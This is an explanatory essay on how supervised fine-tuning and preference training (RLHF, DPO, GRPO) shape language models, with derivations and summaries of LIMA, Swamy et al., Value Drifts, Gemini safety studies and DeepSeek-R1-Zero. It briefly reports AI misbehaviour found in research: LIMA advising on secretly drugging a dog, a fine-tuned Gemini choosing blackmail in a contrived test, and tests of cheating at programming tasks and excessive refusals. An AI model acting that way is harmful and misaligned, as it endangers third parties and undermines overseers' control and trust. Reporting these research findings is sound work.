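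Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, reproduce a derivation that makes this explicit. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in the direction $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,]$, which raises the probability of answers in proportion to their reward. Imitation of a demonstrated answer $y^*$ can take the same form:

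$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}\{y=y^*\}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{y=y^*\}$ is 1 if the answer exactly matches the demonstration and 0 otherwise. Imitation is thus equivalent to reinforcement learning in which the reward for an exact match is one divided by its current probability, and the reward for any other answer is zero, whether it is a harmless paraphrase or a dangerous falsehood. The reward for an exact match is 2 if the model already gives that answer half the time, and 1,000 if it gives it once in a thousand attempts.

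In practice, a network that learns one sentence usually becomes more likely to write similar ones, so paraphrases benefit too. The imitation loss doesn't grade errors by importance, but this would do no harm if the model could match its demonstrators perfectly. It matters when the model can't avoid errors, because it was trained on few examples or can't represent the demonstrator's behaviour. The loss then doesn't push those errors toward unimportant things. Jiang and colleagues describe a proposed correction that scales each token's loss by the probability the model gave it. This reduces the very large rewards for unlikely tokens, but it doesn't distinguish "combine" from "Always".

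### The best policy under a KL penalty

The preference stage can grade errors, but it depends heavily on the model it starts from. For a single prompt, the objective from the first section is to choose the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

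where dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. From here on, $\pi^*$ means this policy and not a demonstrator. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

$$\beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The sum is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales.

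The table works this out for three possible answers.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, $\beta = 1$ | Best policy, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Less common | 0.09 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

With $\beta = 1$, the rare answer's weight is $0.01 \times e^3$, or 0.20. The three weights add up to 1.35, so the rare answer's probability is 0.15. The common answer is still more likely despite its lower reward, because it started 90 times as likely as the rare one. Halving $\beta$ squares each multiplier, so the rare answer's becomes $e^6$, or 403, and the policy now gives that answer 72% of the time.

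If a fourth answer has the same reward of 3 but a reference probability of one in a million, the best policy would give it about 15 times in a million with $\beta = 1$ and about 72 times in a million with $\beta = 0.5$. To become as likely as the common answer, it would need an $r/\beta$ 13.7 higher than that answer's, which means a reward almost 7 points higher when $\beta = 0.5$. At moderate settings, then, the preference stage mostly redistributes probability among answers that the starting model already gives at a noticeable rate.

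This limit is not absolute. InstructGPT's $\beta$ was only 0.02, so in theory a lead of 0.27 points would have been enough. But the formula assumes perfect optimisation, and a reinforcement learning algorithm can only reward answers that the policy produces. With about eight episodes per prompt, the chance of sampling a one-in-a-million answer to a given prompt is about eight in a million. A weaker penalty also gives the policy more room to over-optimise the reward.

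Any particular wording of a long answer is extremely improbable, so the relevant probability is the combined probability of all answers of a given kind. A policy can reach a rare kind of answer gradually if intermediate answers earn more reward than its usual ones, or if it learns a useful habit on other prompts where that habit is more common.

Demonstrations don't have this sampling problem because a person supplies the answer. The implied reward for matching that answer is largest when the model is least likely to produce it, and for the fourth answer it is a million. If the demonstration stage raises the fourth answer's probability to one in a hundred, that answer is in the same position as the rare answer in the table, and the preference stage can make it the usual one. This is the clearest theoretical reason for putting demonstrations before comparisons, although a good prompt or suitable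 pretraining text would also make the answer likely enough to sample.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

The derivation assumes the reward is known, but developers have to estimate it from comparisons. The comparisons depend only on differences between scores, so they can't determine how two groups of answers score relative to each other if nobody has compared answers across the groups. For example, if people compare English answers only with English ones and French answers only with French ones, developers could add 100 to every French answer's score and the scores would fit people's choices equally well.

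Liu and colleagues show how this arises in a reward model that is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = \eta \cdot \phi(x,y)$. The predicted choice depends only on

$$\eta \cdot \big[\phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)\big]$$

If a feature has the same value for both answers in every pair, it cancels out, and the comparisons provide no information about its weight. For example, if no compared answer contains a web link, a weight of +10 on links fits the data exactly as well as a weight of −10. In a large network, the effect of links on the reward would depend on the network's earlier training and on the features it associates with links. If that effect is positive, reinforcement learning will add links, whether or not people prefer them.

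The coverage of the comparison data is the range of outputs it represents. The KL penalty helps keep the policy within that range by holding it near a reference model whose answers people have compared, and new rounds of comparisons extend coverage as the policy moves. The starting model therefore limits the preference stage in two ways, because it determines which answers the policy is likely to produce and which ones labellers see. If it never produces a certain kind of good answer, the reward model may not score such answers highly.

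### Deriving DPO

Direct preference optimisation, the method used for Llama 3, follows from the formula for the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023. They read the formula backwards. Given a reward, it yields the best policy, but given a policy, it also yields the reward for which that policy would be best:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

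$Z(x)$ would be hopeless to compute, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels. Putting this expression into the loss for a reward model gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

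The three answers in the table provide a check. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy raises the rare answer from 0.01 to 0.72, so its implied reward is $0.5 \times \log 72$, or 2.14. The common answer falls from 0.90 to 0.16, so its implied reward is −0.86. The two implied rewards differ by 3 points, the same as the original rewards.

DPO simplifies the comparison stage by removing the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop, in which the policy generates answers during training. It still uses comparisons and a reference policy, which is usually a model already trained on demonstrations, so it doesn't replace the demonstration stage.

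DPO also keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, which can fail when many people's choices are combined. Suppose one labeller ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so a reward model and DPO would both fit it badly. Swamy and colleagues make the assumption for most of their analysis but acknowledge that it is unreasonable for data from many raters.

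DPO depends more on coverage than reinforcement learning does. Its loss depends only on how much the two compared answers' probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose both start at 0.10, and training lowers the preferred answer to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.005. The loss falls because the gap in log probability widens by 2.3, but 14.5% of the probability has moved to other answers, which may never have been compared. In reinforcement learning, the policy would sample some of those answers, and the KL penalty would penalize them. Swamy and colleagues cite a proof by Song and colleagues (2024) that methods like DPO need broader coverage for this reason.

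### The puzzle of the reward model

If DPO solves the same problem in one step, it is hard to see what a developer gains from a reward model and reinforcement learning. The comparisons contain all the human information, and every later step is computation on them. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no computation on data can add information about their source, so fitting a reward model can lose information but cannot add any.

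Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes can produce exactly the same policy. Their first theorem covers training without a reference policy, where a bonus for randomness replaces the KL penalty. It assumes that the reward models and the policies can express the same set of reward functions, and that training finds the exact optimum at each step. Under these assumptions, the best policy for the fitted reward model is the one that direct fitting would choose, regardless of how few comparisons there are or what they cover. A second theorem shows the same equivalence between DPO and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, provided that the policy class also contains the best of all possible policies.

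SPIN, a self-play method, trains a model to prefer demonstrated answers to its own. In a related theorem, Swamy and colleagues show that the simplest version of SPIN gives the same average update as ordinary imitation. The model's own answers contribute $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$, which is always zero because the probabilities add up to 1.

Exact optimisation is unrealistic for a large network, and so is the assumption that the policy class contains the ideal policy. The assumption that the policy and reward model classes match is closer to practice, because developers often build both from the same network. Swamy and colleagues therefore tried to reproduce the theorem's conditions and see whether the difference disappeared.

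They used Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summarisation task with Pythia, a family of small open language models. The policy and the reward model started from the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations and learned from the same comparisons. In the offline version, DPO trained on the human comparisons. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. Because both versions used DPO, the choice of training algorithm could not explain any difference in their results.

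The online version's summaries still won more often when GPT-4o judged them, by 10 to 12 percentage points in an experiment that varied the number of comparisons. Online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human data. A second pass of offline DPO did not close the gap with online training.

### Judging as the easier thing to learn

Swamy and colleagues explain the difference by what has to be learned. Often it is easier to check a solution than to find one, as with a sudoku. A reward model only has to judge finished answers, and a simple rule may be enough for that. A policy has to choose each token with all the possible continuations in view. In symbols, the ideal policy's preference for a next token $a$ after the text $s$ depends on

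$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{\xi} e^{r(\xi)}$$

where the sum runs over every complete answer $\xi$ that begins with $s$ followed by $a$. Even if $r$ is simple, $Q$ can be very complicated.

In a maze, for example, a system that judges routes only needs to learn that good ones reach the exit without going through walls, which it can learn from a modest number of examples. To find its way from anywhere, it needs to know the right direction at every junction. DPO has to learn those directions from the comparisons. A reward model can learn the simple rule for judging routes first, and reinforcement learning then computes the directions. This adds no human information, but it narrows the choice of policies to those that are best for some simple reward.

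One objection to this explanation is that the reward model and the policy are networks of the same size, so going by parameter count, neither should be easier to fit. In reply, Swamy and colleagues rely on evidence that large networks trained in the usual way tend to find simple functions first and need fewer examples to learn them.

People can judge a backflip or a summary more easily than they can produce one, which is a reason to collect comparisons instead of demonstrations. A separate claim is that a network learns to judge outputs more easily than it learns to produce them. This is a reason to fit a reward model to the comparisons after collecting them.

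Swamy and colleagues tested several rival explanations.

| Explanation for the online advantage | Evidence against it as the whole story |
|---|---|
| The policy's own answers are valuable in themselves | Their labels come from a model fitted to the old comparisons |
| Online training stays closer to the reference policy | Both versions had the same kind of penalty |
| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the prompts barely helped |
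| Reward models benefit more from varied data | The advantage remained with summaries from a single policy |
| Reward models generalise better to new answers | They do, but they are already more accurate on familiar ones, which needs explaining |

For the last of these, the researchers compared ordinary reward models with the rewards implied by DPO. The ordinary models were better at predicting held-out preferences and at picking the best of many summaries. Removing the reference policy from DPO's implied reward recovered only some of the accuracy. This fits the idea that scoring an answer through its token probabilities is the harder task. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one of equal size, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't take much capacity.

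They then tried to make the advantage disappear. If judging is easier than writing because writing involves planning, online training should help less with very short answers, so they asked for two-word summaries. Online training improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. In another test, the reward was a version of ROUGE, which scores overlap with a reference summary. Judging by that standard requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference could write it. Online training gave no improvement there, although another pass of offline DPO gave a small one, so there was still room to improve.

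Both results match the prediction, but other explanations also fit them. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so the comparisons cover them much better. The argument from coverage would therefore also predict a smaller gap. In the ROUGE test, the reward model had no access to the reference summary of a new post and may have been inaccurate, in which case it wouldn't help under any theory. The main experiments also used small models on one task, with another language model as the judge.

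Other researchers explain the general pattern differently. According to Swamy and colleagues, Tang and colleagues (2024) ruled out alternatives and concluded that feedback on the policy's own answers is what matters, while Song and colleagues' proof points to coverage. Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes, and claim only that they found less evidence against their own explanation than against the others. They have not confirmed its prediction that the online advantage should vanish with unlimited comparisons, because the data would then determine the right choice at every token. In their experiments, the advantage stayed about the same as the data grew, which they attribute to the dataset being far too small to reach that point.

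None of these experiments tested the demonstration stage, since every policy and reward model started from a model fine-tuned on demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues expect a similar argument to hold for that stage. Instead of imitating the demonstrations directly, a developer could fit a reward to them and optimise the policy against it, as Palan and colleagues did with their robots. Swamy and colleagues also expect reinforcement learning to have a larger advantage in long tasks that need planning, such as conversations of many turns and work by agents. Imitation errors can also compound the most in these tasks.

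## Experiments that shorten or remove the preference stage

In OpenAI's tests, labellers preferred InstructGPT to its supervised baseline 73% of the time. But OpenAI had trained that baseline mostly on short answers to prompts that labellers had made up, and better demonstrations might have narrowed the gap. Several later experiments provide evidence on how much comparisons add once the demonstrations are good.

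### A thousand careful demonstrations

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made the best-known case for dropping the preference stage. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, with no comparisons and no reinforcement learning. They were testing what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples in a consistent style should be enough for the later training.

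Zhou and colleagues took 400 of the demonstrations from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote another 200 themselves and adapted 50 from a research dataset. They made the prompts as varied as they could but kept the answers in the style of a helpful assistant. The examples averaged about 750 tokens, far more than InstructGPT's demonstrations typically had.

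Crowdworkers compared LIMA with other assistants on 300 prompts. LIMA's answer won or tied 65% of the time against text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with PPO. The figures were 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also did better than Alpaca 65B, which started from the same LLaMA model but was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

Smaller experiments supported the hypothesis. With a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average rating by half a point on a six-point scale, but using up to 16 times as many examples made no difference. LIMA was fine-tuned without any dialogues, and 45% of its replies in live chats were rated excellent. Adding 30 conversations to the fine-tuning data raised this to 76%. Thirty conversations can't teach a model much about the world, so the model must already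 have had most of the ability it needed to converse.

The head-to-head results are harder to interpret. They count ties in LIMA's favour, and GPT-4's answer was strictly better 57% of the time. The opponents also came from different pretrained models, so the test compares whole products rather than fine-tuning methods. The results show that good demonstrations can achieve a lot, but Zhou and colleagues did not test whether adding a preference stage would improve LIMA.

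LIMA also relied on human judgements in the form of votes. Zhou and colleagues picked high-scoring Stack Exchange questions and kept the top answer only if its score was at least 10. They chose the Reddit stories from highly upvoted posts. Askell and colleagues had used votes on the same two sites to train preference models, but Zhou and colleagues used them only to choose which answers to imitate, as OpenAI did with labellers' ratings in FeedME.

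LIMA was sometimes unreliable, failing to do what the prompt asked in 6 of the 50 cases the researchers examined. It responded safely to 6 of 10 malicious requests, and gave one user advice on secretly drugging a neighbour's dog. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often produce a weak response. A preference stage might help because people judge the model's own bad answers, which LIMA's training never included.

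### When judges reward style

In the same month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, described models that learned style well from demonstrations but little else. They fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of text, mostly conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

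The researchers then tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The table gives the percentage of exact answers. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| LLaMA model | Before fine-tuning | General ChatGPT conversations | ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on general conversations made the models' answers look more like ChatGPT's but also made them less accurate. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained imitator and 83% for a second ChatGPT answer. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

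Gudibande and colleagues agree with LIMA that a model's knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, but their results cast doubt on how Zhou and colleagues tested that claim. If demonstrations mainly teach style and judges mainly notice style, a fine-tuned model will do well in head-to-head tests whether or not its answers are correct. Using a model as the judge doesn't solve this problem. GPT-4's verdicts followed the same trends as the crowdworkers' in both studies, but this may only mean that GPT-4 also mainly notices style.

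*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either school mathematics or multi-step reasoning questions. The specialised models were far more accurate. But when GPT-4o judged the mathematics answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers, even though many were wrong. LIMA's finding that more examples don't help also rested on a model's ratings of helpfulness, so it may not hold for accuracy.

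Answer length may have had a similar effect. LIMA's Stack Exchange answers averaged more than 500 tokens and its wikiHow answers about 1,800, and Zhou and colleagues do not correct for length in their main results. Stiennon and colleagues had found that length explained about a third of their larger policy's lead over imitation. An uncorrected win rate can therefore overstate the value of long demonstrations, or of a preference stage that teaches a model to write more.

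There is less evidence from inside models. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned a small Gemma model separately on four tasks and compared its internal activations before and after. Their direction barely changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 means identical. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features. The similarity of those features fell as low as 0.56 in a late layer. This suggests that fine-tuning can change particular features considerably while barely changing the overall direction of the activations. But part of the drop may have occurred because the autoencoder was fitted only to the original model. Chopra also started from a model that Google had already trained to follow instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a first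 demonstration stage changes.

### Splitting an annotation budget

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, asked how a developer should divide a fixed budget between demonstrations and comparisons. They ran more than 1,000 fine-tuning experiments on pretrained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on demonstrations first, then used DPO to train it on comparisons. A second preference method gave similar patterns.

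They trained a separate model for each of four tasks. GPT-4o judged the summaries of Reddit posts and the helpfulness of answers. They used benchmark accuracy to measure instruction following and school mathematics. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, and demonstrations made up all, three-quarters, half, a quarter or none of the total.

The researchers first assumed that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. With fewer than 1,000 examples, spending the whole budget on demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, the best mix usually contained more comparisons, often about three for every demonstration. The same pattern appeared on the two tasks that didn't use a judge, so bias in GPT-4o's judgments can't fully explain it.

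They found that on summaries, helpfulness and mathematics, training on 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons worked about as well as training on 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons. The larger set had more of both, so the additional demonstrations apparently did no good and may have done harm.

The researchers then varied the prices. Generating their mathematics data with GPT-4o had cost about $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison, a ratio of roughly 2:1. At that ratio, 10,000 demonstrations cost as much as 2,500 demonstrations and 15,000 comparisons. For human work, they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. They describe this as a ratio between 2:1 and 1:1, but the figures give a ratio between 1.5:1 and 0.75:1. WebGPT's demonstrators took 15 minutes per item and its judges took 10, which is also a ratio of 1.5:1.

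Raghavendra and colleagues also simulated cost ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Spending mainly on demonstrations made sense only with small budgets or when a demonstration cost much less than a comparison. Otherwise, it was better to buy some demonstrations and then switch to comparisons, as Meta did with Llama 2.

These results are more consistent with LIMA's than they seem. LIMA used 1,000 examples, which is about where Raghavendra and colleagues found that comparisons become worth collecting. And if further demonstrations stop improving a model, as Zhou and colleagues reported, that is a reason to spend additional money on something else.

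The size of the benefit depends on the task. In mathematics, even the best split gave only modest gains over demonstrations alone. The experiments used fixed sets of comparisons and models under 10 billion parameters, so they don't show what fresh comparisons would add to a larger model. Each comparison also contains a complete preferred answer, which could have served as a demonstration. Training a model to imitate only the preferred answers would help show how much of the benefit comes from the judgement and how much from the text.

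### New inputs and varied answers

Measuring only average quality can miss other effects of the preference stage. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared how supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and best-of-$n$ selection affect a model's performance on inputs unlike its training data and the variety of its answers. They found that RLHF generalised better than supervised fine-tuning but produced less varied answers.

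The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty suggests why diversity falls. Suppose that the supervised model gives two answers equally often and that 52.5% of people prefer the first. In the Bradley–Terry model, that preference means the first answer's reward is 0.1 points higher. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the best policy multiplies the odds by $e^{0.1/0.02}$, or 148, and gives the first answer 99.3% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, but it pushes the model in that direction.

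Too much imitation can also make a model's outputs less diverse. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares a moderately fine-tuned model with one fine-tuned until its training loss was almost zero. The second model's next-token predictions had a lower average entropy, or uncertainty (0.024 versus 0.184). On a mathematics test, its single-attempt accuracy was slightly higher (15.8% versus 15.2%), but it solved a smaller share of problems in at least one of several attempts (27.0% versus 30.5%). This may be one reason why surplus demonstrations helped so little in the budget experiments.

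*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both reduced the variety of answers to mathematics problems, and that reinforcement learning reduced it much more. The rewards there came from checking answers, so rewards that don't come from comparisons can also reduce variety. The measure of variety matters too, because *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that the two kinds of training affect the spread of next-token predictions differently from the variety of finished texts.

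The advantage in generalisation may depend heavily on the demonstrations. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), researchers trained models on one task and tested them on a wider set. Every recipe that included supervised fine-tuning left the model worse overall than before training, while reinforcement learning alone improved it. The researchers attribute the decline to the model learning to answer in one fixed format.

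*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces much of supervised fine-tuning's poor generalisation to training prompts that never vary. When the prompts were varied and the demonstrations included worked reasoning, supervised fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on a set of decision-making tasks. Neither study tested human comparisons on open-ended requests, but together they suggest that any later stage will look better at generalising if the supervised baseline was trained on narrow data.

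### Which stage sets a model's values

A model can give helpful answers and still take positions that its developers did not choose. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked such positions through both training stages in four pretrained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. At regular points during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, including whether to stop immigration.

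At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o classified each answer by giving probabilities that it supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. Averaging these over a topic $T$ gives $v_t(T)_s$, the expected probability of stance $s$ at checkpoint $t$. The main measure is the change between the start and end of a stage:

$$M_s = v_{\text{end}}(T)_s - v_{\text{start}}(T)_s$$

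For example, if the share of the model's answers on immigration that are neutral rises from 30% to 68%, the change is 0.38. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. With WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, a 3-billion-parameter Llama became more neutral on immigration by 0.38, and reached that level within the first 9% of training. With Alpaca's task-oriented examples, the same model became more supportive by 0.15 and hardly more neutral. These shifts matched the stances in the data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive, although teaching values was not the main purpose of either dataset.

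Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on two widely used preference datasets, comparing PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy. They conclude that this stage changed the models' stances very little. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer rose after training on UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
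|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues count the 0.15 change that Alpaca produced on immigration as evidence that supervised fine-tuning sets values. PPO and SimPO produced larger changes on climate change, so the conclusion fits those results less well.

The paper attributes the small changes to the lack of what it calls a value gap. In both preference datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed mainly in tone, length or style. Such pairs can't teach a reward model which position people prefer.

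To test this explanation, the researchers had another model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained some models to prefer the supportive answers and others the opposing ones. When they rewarded support, DPO raised the Llama model's probability of supporting immigration by 0.53, and SimPO raised it by 0.15. When they rewarded opposition, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. PPO hardly changed the model in either direction, but a weaker KL penalty allowed larger shifts.

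The preference stage can therefore change a model's positions if the comparisons show a clear difference and the penalty allows it, but the standard preference datasets mostly lacked that difference. The demonstration datasets happened to have strong leanings, so the study doesn't show that the demonstration stage is inherently better at teaching values.

### Demonstrations with preferences already in them

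WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral, refusal-like replies. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that this is why models trained on WildChat became neutral. The tendency may have come from OpenAI's own preference stage. Gudibande and colleagues saw a similar transfer when their models learned ChatGPT's way of declining requests and produced less toxic text.

In 2026, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two versions scored similarly on tests of unsafe answers, excessive refusals, cheating at programming tasks and choices in moral dilemmas. The researchers had not expected this, and they caution that it may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

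This is unusually direct evidence, but commenters on the post asked how much of the behaviour came from pretraining alone, and whether "SFT" included training on another model's answers. One suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be ineffective, in which case removing it would change little.

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a follow-up by the same team, shows how much the source of the demonstrations matters. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data. When the answers came from the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fine-tuned model often would not accept that the year was 2026, and it was more likely to choose blackmail in a contrived test. Both traits largely disappeared when the researchers used Olmo's original answers to the same prompts.

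The researchers identified 734 prompts for which one of the answers mentioned a date. Dropping these and keeping Gemini's answers to the rest did not remove the confusion about dates, but keeping the prompts and replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's did.

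## Experiments that remove the demonstration stage or merge the two

The experiments in the previous section kept the demonstrations and varied the training that followed. Fewer researchers have tried removing the demonstrations and keeping the later training. OpenAI and Anthropic both started their 2022 assistants from some form of demonstration. More direct tests came in 2025, some using comparisons and others using rewards computed by a program.

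### Comparisons without demonstrations

In their budget experiments, Raghavendra and colleagues ran DPO directly on pretrained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The smaller models improved little or not at all on any of the four tasks. With enough comparisons, larger models got better at summarising and following instructions but made only modest progress in school mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning improved models of every size steadily as the data grew.

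The researchers then trained the 8-billion-parameter model on a fixed total of 10,000 examples, of which none, 100 or 1,000 were demonstrations. Devoting less than 10% of the data to demonstrations improved results on analytical benchmarks such as GSM8k, a set of school word problems, by 15% to 20%. Instruction following improved more gradually. The pattern also held for KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad.

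The researchers read 50 of the models' GSM8k answers to see what the demonstrations had changed. The pretrained model often replied with a number or a short phrase, despite instructions to use numbered steps. DPO alone raised the average length from 289 to 568 characters, but many answers rambled and few followed the format.

In one problem, a pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of heels combined. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much. The model trained on 10,000 comparisons wrote that the boots and heels together cost "38 + 0", then repeated that line until the end of its output. The model trained on 1,000 demonstrations alone laid out its steps properly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. After training on 9,000 comparisons as well, it gave the right answer, $104.

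Raghavendra and colleagues blame the reference policy. The pretrained model rarely reasons in steps, so a policy that learns to do so must move far from that model, which DPO penalizes. Weakening the penalty helped slightly. A few demonstrations solve the problem by moving the reference policy itself toward step-by-step reasoning.

The comparisons may also have been part of the problem. Both answers in each mathematics pair came from a Llama model that had already learned from 1,000 demonstrations, so in many pairs both probably used the numbered format. Features that both answers share cancel out, so these pairs do little to teach the format. The pretrained model's one-word answers never appeared in a pair, so training could not directly make them less likely. DPO also used a learning rate one-tenth of that for supervised fine-tuning, which may be too low for a model that has to change so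 much.

These runs show that DPO on a fixed set of answers the model didn't write benefits greatly from a few demonstrations, but not that every method of learning from comparisons needs them. In 2019, for example, GPT-2 learned a cheerful style from comparisons alone, though its own samples already included some cheerful text.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a much larger model without the demonstration stage and reported very large gains. They trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, on mathematics, coding and logic problems. They gave the model a short instruction to write out its reasoning and then its answer, each between markers. They called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

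The reward was verifiable. For mathematics, a program checked the final answer against the known one, and for code it ran a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for using the markers correctly. Training used no human comparisons between answers and no reward model.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the policy write several answers to each question, 16 in this case. It then measures each answer's reward $r_i$ against the rest of the group:

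$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

The advantage $A_i$ determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of answer $i$. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 16 answers are wrong, their rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the question.

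This is the same exploration problem that stopped policies in Montezuma's Revenge. DeepSeek's pretrained model avoided it because it could already solve some of the problems. It started at 15.6% accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students. If a model solves a question at that rate, a group of 16 answers contains at least one right answer 93% of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, the figure would be 1.6%.

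After 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME had risen to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. The model also reasoned at greater length and increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, although the researchers had given it no examples of this during training.

The KL penalty did little to hold the policy near its starting point. Its weight was only 0.001, and every 400 steps the researchers replaced the reference policy with the latest version of the model, so the penalty no longer measured distance from the starting point.

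R1-Zero was trained without a separate demonstration stage, but it had already learned to predict a great deal of human reasoning, including worked solutions, during pretraining. Guo and colleagues write that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and they credit this for the model's ability to produce plausible solutions. Some of the web pages in the data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek says it did not include them deliberately.

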